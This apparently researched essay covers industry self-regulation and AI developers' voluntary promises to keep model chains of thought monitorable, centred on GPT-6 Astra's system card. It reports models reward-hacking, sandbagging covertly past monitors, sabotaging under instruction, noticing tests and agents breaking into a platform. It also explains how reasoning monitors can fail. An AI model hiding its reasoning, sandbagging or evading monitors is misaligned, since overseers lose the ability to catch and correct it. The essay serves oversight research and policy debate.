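# When industry self-regulation works, and whether AI developers' promises to keep model reasoning readable can last

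## Industry self-regulation and readable AI reasoning: the basics

Industry self-regulation means that firms in an industry jointly set and apply rules for their own conduct without a law requiring them to. Advertisers, broadcasters, drug makers and chemical producers have tried it. According to a legal reference text on FindLaw, the rules lead to outcomes that firms acting separately in the market would not reach, and the constraint does not come directly from government.

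Firms seldom regulate themselves out of charity. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argued that shareholders and competitors soon force out managers who spend on the public good with no return. In his account, firms usually regulate themselves because of the threat of legislation and pressure from boycotts, lawsuits and protests.

Artificial intelligence is a newer case. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can read much of the text that their models write while working through a problem, and they search it for signs of misbehavior. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) observes that most leading developers appear to regard this ability as important. Whether it lasts depends largely on voluntary promises, and on whether developers keep them when a rival could gain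 by breaking its own.

### Promises, codes, programs and laws

The least binding commitment is a single firm's promise. A supermarket that announces it will stop selling eggs from caged hens binds nobody else and can change its mind next year. In a joint code, several firms sign the same text, but the text alone gives nobody a way to check who follows it.

A program is an organized scheme with members, a code and sometimes checks and penalties. The Australian Treasury's *Chapter 3*, part of a government inquiry into consumer markets, describes programs ranging from simple codes of ethics to codes drafted as precisely as statutes, with procedures for settling customers' disputes. In a Canadian chemical industry program cited in the Treasury's *Chapter 7*, every member company undergoes a verification check every three years. A check carried out by someone other than the firm is called third-party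 verification. A sanction is a penalty for breaking the program's rules, such as expulsion, a fine, lost insurance or public exposure. According to Lenox, sanctions are limited because antitrust law rules out many of them and a member that dislikes its punishment can leave.

When the state legally requires every firm to follow the industry's code, no firm can leave it. Lenox objects that such a code resembles ordinary regulation and probably keeps few of the efficiencies that made self-regulation attractive.

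One well-known way voluntary arrangements go wrong is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any oneself. Fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia lowered their catch limits and earned more as the stock recovered, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. A boat that kept fishing at the old rate would have shared in the recovery without giving anything up.

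Adverse selection occurs when a program attracts mainly the firms with the most to hide, because joining is cheap and improves their image. If any restaurant can buy a "clean kitchen" sticker without an inspection, a restaurant with mice has the most reason to buy one. Moral hazard is carelessness that comes from protection, as when a driver with full theft insurance stops locking the car. Lenox argues that program membership can have the same effect, because a firm that can show a court it followed recognized practices has less reason to spend money on improving them.

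Symbolic adoption means signing a code without changing conduct. An office does the same when it sets out recycling bins but empties them into the general waste. Lenox calls such firms laggards and thinks they free-ride on the efforts of a few committed members whose conduct gives the membership its value.

Despite all this, firms often cooperate because they share a reputation, meaning that outsiders cannot tell them apart and one firm's failure damages all of them. For example, a single case of food poisoning can drive customers away from every oyster bar in a town, including the clean ones.

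### Chains of thought and the monitors that read them

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes it as usually, but not always, legible to people. Developers train models to reason this way through reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. The score normally depends only on the final result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this matters for safety because the ungraded reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

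Current models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks because of how they are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only as a written token, which the model reads as new input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper for long division. People can usually follow that text because the model learned its language from human writing.

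Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without writing readable text. To measure it, they break the model's calculation into elementary operations, each taking at most two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path between readable tokens. For a transformer with L layers, internal vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D). Their upper bound for the largest version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T. At the maximum text length the total is 11,662, of which text length contributes only 340, so giving such a model a longer text adds almost nothing to the reasoning it can do without writing readable text.

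The argument shows that some of the reasoning on a hard task must appear in the text, but not that the incriminating part will. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where that part was missing, though only for harmless behaviors and in models of at most 31 billion parameters.

The text has still been very useful in practice. A monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious cases. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or have a person review it. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or sabotage a task often write plainly that they are doing so, and Korbak and colleagues cite the phrase "Let's hack". Reading the text has also helped researchers notice when a model has detected that it is being tested, which a record of its actions might never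 reveal.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehavior from what the monitor can see. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured it with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some evaluations, the researchers changed something in the model's surroundings, such as planting a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the text that the change had affected the model's behavior. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitorability was weak in places, and very low in one test of reasoning about flattery.

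The risks are no longer confined to test environments. Davies and Bearman recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. This is OpenAI's own estimate of what would have happened, but it explains why developers want to keep their models' reasoning readable.

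### How the text can stop being useful

The best-known threat to readable reasoning is training that rewards or punishes its content. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Yan and Hewitt (2026) report in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that several earlier experiments found that training against a monitor can make reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues also describe subtler threats. For example, human raters who see the reasoning can unintentionally favor answers whose reasoning looks pleasant.

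Yan and Hewitt then showed that scoring only the output can also do harm if the scoring is faulty. They trained three models on three tasks with deliberately wrong scores. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the score rewarded going over it. By the end of training, the models did what the faulty score favored in 87% of cases on average, against 5% for models trained on correct scores. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases, and the reasoning mostly kept discussing the task as the prompt had stated it. Describing in the training prompts what the score seemed to reward raised monitorability by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

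These were contrived faults in fairly small models. OpenAI's 2025 study looked at two of the company's large training runs and found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning. But two runs are a small sample, and they predate GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

A model's reasoning can also become unreadable without anyone intending it. Scoring a model on correct answers doesn't reward good English, and as a developer does more of this training, the influence of the human writing the model first learned from may weaken. Davies and Bearman cite research that found leading models already using words in ways unnatural to human readers. When OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language interpretations beside them. This loss of readability is at least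 easy to see, and Davies and Bearman propose tracking it with a legibility score from 0 to 4.

A change in model design could remove the need for written reasoning altogether. Opaque reasoning, often called neuralese, is carried out in a model's internal numbers and never written down. One research design feeds the model's internal state back in as the next input, with no token in between. Results from the upper layers can then return to the lower ones without becoming text, so the limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for transformers no longer applies. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that hidden depth in openly available models has grown slowly over recent years and would probably continue to do so under ordinary scaling. They also found that designs of this sort could increase it greatly.

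Recurrent depth is a milder change. The model passes the same input through some of its layers repeatedly, so it computes more before it writes anything, but it still writes out its reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two such models, known as Ouro, with four, six and eight passes. More passes lowered monitorability on three of eight tasks, and neither shorter reasoning nor worse performance accounted for the drop. Davies and Bearman write that no leading model has been confirmed to use fully latent reasoning.

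Even without a new design, models may become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. A larger model does more computation for each token, which allows more reasoning inside the network. OpenAI found that a smaller model given longer to reason could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The extra computing cost is one form of the monitorability tax, which is what a developer gives up in cost, speed or capability to keep a model monitorable. As models improve, fewer dangerous tasks will require written reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues concede that some may never have required it.

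Controllability is a model's ability to shape its chain of thought when instructed to. High controllability suggests that a model could hide something in its reasoning, though it does not show that the model does so. Davies and Bearman want developers to report controllability for this reason.

### What the 2025 position paper asked for

The paper by Korbak and colleagues has 41 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked developers to build good evaluations of monitorability, to publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards (the safety and testing reports that accompany new models), and to consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer whose model became less monitorable during training might go back to an earlier version, and one that released a model whose design makes its reasoning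 unreadable might document its reasons.

The paper only made recommendations. Its authors spoke for themselves and not necessarily for their employers. No company signed anything, and the paper included no checks or sanctions, so it falls short of even a joint code. The authors were also wary of firmer commitments. They thought it plausible that supervising a model's reasoning directly could make the model safer. If so, an unconditional commitment to leave the reasoning alone would block a useful method. They also accepted that a developer might justifiably trade slightly lower monitorability for much better alignment.

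A promise to keep reasoning readable to the developer's own monitors is different from a promise to publish it. A company can search every line internally and show its customers only a summary, or publish every line of reasoning that has become gibberish. Korbak and colleagues took no position on whether developers should show users the raw text, because a company whose customers read the reasoning would come under pressure to train it to look respectable, and that training could destroy its value to monitors. Davies and Bearman add that competitors could train their own models on published reasoning, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They favor giving qualified outsiders access under agreed terms. Developers have already shared raw chains of thought in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

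### Who pays and who benefits

A developer that turns down a faster but less readable design bears the whole loss, but much of the benefit goes to the companies its agents might otherwise have broken into, to the public, and to rivals who would have shared the blame.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose each of four developers can spend 2 units to keep its models readable, and each one that does so provides a benefit of 1 unit to all four, including itself. If all four spend, each receives 4 units, for a net gain of 2. If one stops while the others continue, it receives 3 units and spends nothing, for a net gain of 3. If all four stop for this reason, none of them gains anything.

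The outlook is less bleak than the arithmetic suggests, because readable reasoning also helps a developer find faulty tests and misbehaving products before customers do. Lenox found that a core of large firms may keep up a common effort while others free ride, since the large firms have the most to lose if it fails. But as Davies and Bearman note, each AI developer may hesitate to make the sacrifices this requires without some assurance that its competitors are making them too, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether they are.

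## What AI developers have promised, and what GPT-6 Astra changed

AI developers' statements about readable reasoning are of three kinds. A binding rule commits a company to do or avoid something in every case. A stated aim describes what the company is trying to achieve but does not commit it to succeed. A reporting promise commits the company to publish a measurement whatever the result. All three are voluntary, and a company can drop even a binding rule.

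OpenAI made its main statements in three documents published in 2026. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* appeared on March 5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* came out with the model on September 3, and *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, followed on September 6. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded and Meta later joined, published its *Issue Brief* on January 27, 2026. In the quotations below, CoT means chain of thought.

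| Source and date (2026) | Wording | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, January 27 | "Develop and publish monitorability evaluations" | Reporting, recommended to developers |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 27 | "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'" | Aim, recommended to developers |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 27 | "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning" | Aim, recommended to developers |
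| Frontier Model Forum, January 27 | "Treat CoT monitorability as a key safety feature" | Aim, recommended to developers |
| OpenAI, March 5 | "not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models" | Binding rule |
| OpenAI, March 5 | "start reporting CoT controllability alongside CoT monitorability in system cards" | Reporting promise |
| OpenAI, September 3 | "We remain committed to maintaining monitorability" | Stated aim |
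| OpenAI, September 3 | "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" | Worded as a rule, but an aim until someone defines the limit |
| Pachocki, September 6 | "we have strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process" | Stated aim, about a rule |

### The rule against training on the reasoning

OpenAI's commitment to keep training pressure off the chain of thought is the firmest in the table. The practice began with o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid that model's reasoning from users mainly to protect it from grading in the long term, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

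OpenAI promises only not to apply pressure "directly", which allows indirect effects like the ones Yan and Hewitt produced by scoring only a model's output. The rule covers only frontier models. It also doesn't restrict how OpenAI designs its models, so a developer could follow the rule fully and still build a model that needs much less written reasoning.

Pachocki's version is softer, since a company that has "strived" to keep a rule may not always have kept it. He also explains why the boundary has become harder to hold. When o1-preview came out, a model mostly reasoned and then answered. Current models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with calls to software tools. OpenAI has to grade many of those messages because they are part of what the model does in the world, and the line between messages and reasoning is blurring.

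### The promise to report

A reporting promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a system card includes the promised number. OpenAI promised to include a controllability score from GPT-5.4 Thinking onward, and The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* confirms that this model was the first to have one.

To get the score, OpenAI's researchers built a public test of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters, and the score is the share of attempts in which the model follows that instruction. In March, OpenAI reported scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 reasoning models. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

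Two of the March results looked especially reassuring. Models became worse at controlling their reasoning when they reasoned for longer and when developers trained them more after the initial stage. In one small open model, the controllability score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but admitted that it did not understand why the scores were low or whether they would stay low in more capable models.

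OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in the test, which is that it measures what a model can do at a user's request, while the worry is about a model that hides something for reasons of its own. A low score is therefore better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because a model that can't keep to lowercase letters on request probably can't disguise a plan either.

On April 23, 2026, OpenAI also released most of the datasets in its monitorability test suite and the code for computing the suite's main score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Other developers can now run many of the same tests on their own models, but they are not required to.

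### What the trade body recommended

The Frontier Model Forum addressed model design, which OpenAI's rule does not cover. It advised developers to prefer designs that require a model to write out long reasoning, until interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) can offer similar insight. As an example, it said a developer might turn down a new algorithm that would make a model slightly more capable but make its reasoning much harder to read.

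The recommendations have broad exceptions. Two of the four begin with "all else equal", a condition that seldom holds in a competitive industry. The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Like Korbak and colleagues, it leaves room for grading the steps of a model's reasoning if research shows that this makes models safer. A developer could therefore adopt an opaque design, explain that the benefits outweighed the harm, and still comply with the whole brief.

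Still, the brief goes further than the 2025 paper, whose authors spoke only for themselves, because it comes from a trade body founded by the leading companies and makes similar requests. The trade body did not ask its members to sign anything, and the brief contains no procedure for checking what they do.

### Breaking the rule by accident

A company can unknowingly break a rule against grading a model's reasoning. The software that scores the model's work is complicated, and if any part of it receives the chain of thought along with the answer, that part grades both. This has happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

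OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought and used it to scan earlier training runs. After investigating, it concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have made the affected models substantially harder to monitor. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrusted AI systems, examined this conclusion in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused him.

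The remaining fifth is hard to remove after the fact. Investigators can compare a model before and after the faulty training, but nobody has a copy that went through the same training without the fault. The possible effect is easier to see at Anthropic, because Claude models were for some time much better than OpenAI's at controlling their chains of thought. The accidental training might explain that difference, though the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

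The lapses matter for the promise even if they did little damage. OpenAI's rule describes what the company intends. Until OpenAI had software to look for violations, it could sincerely report that it was following the rule while some of its training broke the rule.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Public concern about Astra began before the model came out. At the start of September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI was using a new technique that would make its models show less of their thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, which runs some of a model's layers repeatedly. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reported design, according to Davies and Bearman. On September 2, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible.

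Pachocki replied that the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he also warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki had a personal stake in the question because he co-wrote the 2025 position paper.

Under the formula that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived for transformers, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the opaque serial depth, so running every layer twice would have about the same effect. That would be a modest change compared with a design that never needs to write anything down. But outsiders can't make much use of this comparison. The researcher Rauno Arike pointed out in an online comment that they don't really know GPT-4's opaque serial depth either. Arike wants all system cards to include the figure. Publishing it would reveal to competitors that a company had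 started using repeated layers, but he thinks they could work that out anyway from rumors and from how well the model performs without written reasoning.

#### OpenAI's own measurements

The system card of September 3 compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave far more detail than the earlier reports. The most striking figures are for controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its reasoning. On chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control, so a model that writes less would otherwise have an advantage. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction.

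One of the reassuring findings from March also did not hold for Astra. Further reinforcement learning had tended to reduce controllability in earlier models, but in Astra controllability rose as that training continued.

OpenAI then measured monitorability in ordinary conditions, without asking the model to hide anything. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and leaves alone 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

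Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning when the monitor could read only the chain of thought. The gap narrowed as the chains got longer, and OpenAI attributes most of the gap to the fact that Astra often writes short chains that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In two of the test environments, the gap remained even when both models' chains were equally long.

Comparing chains of equal length is the right way to find out why monitorability fell, but it overstates how monitorable Astra is in daily use. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra writes much less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it scored lower on monitorability in almost every environment. Monitors that saw only its actions did somewhat better than with GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to quirks of the tests. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally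 did worse.

The adversarial tests, in which OpenAI told the model to escape detection, produced more worrying results. One test covered sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading only the model's reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

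Other tests went better. When Astra attempted sabotage under instruction, a sensitive monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught it almost every time. OpenAI's working system, which has to avoid raising too many false alarms, sometimes failed to give such cases its most urgent rating. OpenAI also gave Astra mathematics problems to solve secretly during a programming task. Astra could solve them only by reasoning at length, and a monitor with full access detected the hidden work every time.

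The difference between these results fits the earlier point that only long calculations have to be written out. A model can underperform on a multiple-choice question without an elaborate plan. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehavior that takes little reasoning. This is less reassuring the more a model can do without writing, and Astra can do a lot more without writing than earlier models could.

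#### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, and the system card includes its findings. The institute measured how well the model does mathematics without written reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for a problem that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes.

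On the institute's own controllability test, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are higher than OpenAI's, but the tests differ, so only the direction of the change is comparable. In both cases, control weakened as the reasoning got longer. The institute could still generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though the model wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors and used more unclear phrases. Some preliminary evidence suggested that its reasoning became less legible late in long tasks.

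The institute found capabilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether the model actually evades monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability. It had little time and could not complete tests of the model working as an agent, where evasion would matter most. The mathematics result may also be too high if Astra's training data included similar problems. But OpenAI had seen the same broad change in its own tests without written reasoning, so such overlap is unlikely to explain all of it.

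#### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI justified the release mainly by saying that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company called good behavior the main protection against harm and monitoring an additional layer. It extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves software tools, which takes considerable computing power. It also said it had no current plans to offer a mode in which the model answers without any written reasoning.

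One weakness in this argument is that part of OpenAI's evidence about Astra's behavior comes from reading its chain of thought, for example to find out whether the model was acting well only because it had noticed a test. Such evidence is less reliable when a model writes less and controls more of what it writes. OpenAI warns in the system card that reasoning about being tested may not remain visible in the text. Counts of what the model did are more reliable, although a model that recognizes a test can behave well just during that test.

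OpenAI also addressed the suspicion that it had broken its own rule. It was "fairly confident" that it had put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning, and "quite confident" that design changes did not explain the rise in controllability. The second statement concerns only the model's control over its written reasoning. It does not address Astra's improved ability to manage without written reasoning, which one would expect recurrent depth to increase.

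If OpenAI is right about the grading, it kept its firmest promise with Astra, and monitorability still fell substantially. Following the rule would then not be enough to preserve monitorability, and that limitation matters more than any violation would. The reporting promise worked, in that OpenAI had to publish an embarrassing number, but it did not commit the company to do anything about it.

### A limit without a number

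The system card contains one new commitment that could have such an effect. OpenAI will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". Alignment generalization means that a model keeps behaving well in situations unlike those in its training.

The commitment does not specify the limit or who would decide that a model had crossed it, and it includes no test, score or date. OpenAI said only that it planned to share more about its approach in the coming months. The exception is also broad, since a company with a new way of showing good behavior could accept any amount of degradation. The commitment is about monitoring in general, and OpenAI states that it might maintain monitorability by means other than written reasoning, such as reading a model's internal activity or training models to confess to misbehavior. It could therefore keep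 this promise even if a model's written reasoning were useless.

Some of this flexibility is reasonable. A fixed score on today's tests might become meaningless when the tests change, and a better monitoring method would be welcome. But a company under pressure to release its next model will find an undefined limit much easier to satisfy than a number it has already published.

Pachocki's essay, published three days after the system card, was considerably more anxious. He called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its models' good behavior carries over to new situations, but wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Besides the blurring of reasoning with other messages, he attributed this to models getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and becoming much more capable without writing any. He hoped that new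 training methods, and monitors with direct access to a model's internals, could make up for some of the loss.

In his view, no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, another stated aim without a threshold. But he did not think voluntary action would be enough, and he wanted developers' existing safety frameworks to become widely mandated requirements, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

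OpenAI's later research gave little reason to treat Astra as an exception. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10, 2026, examined two rough indicators of monitorability, the ability to reason without writing and the ability to control written reasoning. Better initial training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase their control over written reasoning. The researchers expected models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The study also describes monitorability as a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases, its structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use, so OpenAI is relying on a property that its own researchers expect to weaken.

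### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed

The decline extends beyond OpenAI. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns in its system cards, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. They also note that Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but called its reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Both can be true, because a monitor may be able to follow everything a model writes and still learn less from it if the model has started to leave more out.

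The three companies are hard to rank on this evidence because each uses its own tests and settings. OpenAI has published the sharpest decline, but a company that measures carefully and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. Davies and Bearman reviewed only these three developers, so their work doesn't cover what xAI, Meta or the leading Chinese companies have promised or disclosed about readable reasoning. Meta's clearest links to the subject are its membership of the Forum and its employees' part in the 2025 paper.

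The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested models from more than one developer, reported on December 2 a general weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Joint commitments since September

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body in mid-September that would test advanced models before release. The talks had begun before that month's alarms about AI safety. They followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry supervises its own brokers. The companies' separate promises lack a common test for monitorability,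 and such a body could set one.

The companies first reached a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes four points centered on internal controls and independent audits. Each company is to adopt controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models, and a committee of its board is to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but the White House announced no means of enforcement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

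The original accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3 after meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

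None of these deadlines mentions readable reasoning. A company could include monitorability in its plan for technical controls, and an auditor could ask to see the results, but the published timetable requires neither. As Stan notes, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Europe has gone further on reporting. In 2025, Pachocki and his co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice has developers file those reports with the European AI Office.

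## Three views on whether the promises can last

After OpenAI released Astra, people who build, study and write about AI models disagreed over what voluntary promises could still achieve. Some wanted the leading developers to make a joint commitment, and there are reasons to think the developers would keep it. Others saw promises as a way to keep model reasoning readable until governments passed laws. Still others expected competition to drive companies to break any promises they signed.

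Several people hold more than one of these views. Pachocki wants mandatory rules but hopes for voluntary slowdowns until those rules are in place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who put the case about competition most sharply, also wants developers to reach an explicit agreement.

### A few developers can keep a shared promise

Several OpenAI researchers responded to the news about Astra by asking for a joint commitment. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper, wrote that it would be one of the darkest days in AI if a leading developer trained a large model that nobody could monitor. He wanted the companies to jointly commit to never doing so. Jasmine Wang asked for a commitment or standard across several laboratories to avoid neuralese. Micah Carroll wanted companies to agree on bounds for monitorability. He argued that this would serve everyone, since nobody wants a very capable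 model that can do severe harm undetected. But he conceded that choosing the bounds would be hard and that time might be short.

These were requests, not predictions that a commitment would hold. One might hold because so few companies train frontier models. In a small group, each member can watch the others and knows that its own departure could end the arrangement. Lenox draws on game theorists who hold that such cooperation needs a credible threat that the other firms will respond if one breaks the rule.

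The earlier example with four developers shows how the threat works. Each gained 2 units when all four paid to keep their models readable, and one that stopped while the others continued gained 3. Suppose the same choice returns with every new model, and the other three stop paying once they notice that one has stopped. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next model's gains compared with this one's. Keeping the promise is then worth 2 + 2d + 2d² and so on, or 2/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it brings 3 once and nothing afterward, so keeping it is worth more whenever d is above one third. If the others take three models to notice, breaking it brings 3 + 3d + 3d², and d has to exceed about 0.69.

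A patient developer under close observation therefore has good reason to stay honest. But the punishment in this example also harms the public, because the other companies retaliate by letting their own models become unreadable.

#### Developers need monitoring themselves

A company that makes its model's reasoning unreadable also loses a tool for finding the model's faults. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations. He thinks being able to test alignment methods is, for now, arguably more important than the methods themselves, and OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring for this testing. He expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how much developers can trust their monitoring. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that monitoring had long been an important part of how it develops models.

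Carroll made a similar prediction for responsible developers. Mowshowitz extends it to irresponsible ones, arguing that few people will want to use an agent that nobody can rely on, and neither will the company that built it. If they are right, developers would keep some monitorability even without a promise.

#### Club theory

Under club theory, the penalty is losing a reputation that only members enjoy, which is less destructive than retaliation. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the theory to voluntary environmental programs. Economists call a good excludable if its supplier can keep out people who haven't paid, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A sandwich is both, and a public good such as clean air is neither. A club good, such as an uncrowded golf course, is excludable but not rival.

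Members of an environmental program produce a public good, such as cleaner air. In return they get a club good, the right to use the program's name, which each member can use without taking anything from the others. The name matters because some customers, lenders and regulators would reward a clean factory but can't see inside to identify one, and any firm can call itself clean. Joint rules are more believable than one firm's declaration because a single firm can't easily change them. Similarly, a hospital that buys an AI agent can't inspect how the developer trained it, and might prefer an agent from a program it trusts.

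The program earns this trust through two sets of rules. Club standards set out what members must do. The other rules, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords," use outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions to stop members from shirking. Strict standards win more respect but attract fewer members, and a program with few members may stay obscure. But a program that every firm joins can't show customers which firms are best. This could easily happen in an industry with a handful of leading developers. One remedy is to grade members, as the LEED program for green buildings does with its certified, silver, gold and platinum levels.

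The rules also have to stay stable. A sponsor can build a reputation on strict standards and then quietly weaken them, or tighten them after members have spent heavily on joining. Potoski and Prakash describe several safeguards. The US forestry industry's program has a review board of 18 independent experts. The International Organization for Standardization changes a standard only if two thirds of the members who helped develop it and three quarters of all voting members agree. OpenAI's undefined limit on further loss of monitoring has no such safeguard. If the limit were part of a joint standard, OpenAI would find it much harder to change in the week before a launch.

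Some evidence supports the theory. In a study of about 3,700 US facilities, Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that joining a program called ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. But the theory requires somebody to reward the members. If the businesses that buy AI agents don't care whether anyone can read the agents' reasoning, a developer loses nothing by leaving the club.

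Voluntary programs also have political supporters. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called September's White House accord a path toward a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left other questions unanswered.

### Promises can hold until a law replaces them

Pachocki treats voluntary restraint as a temporary measure, to last "until shared safety bars are established". He also wants governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority.

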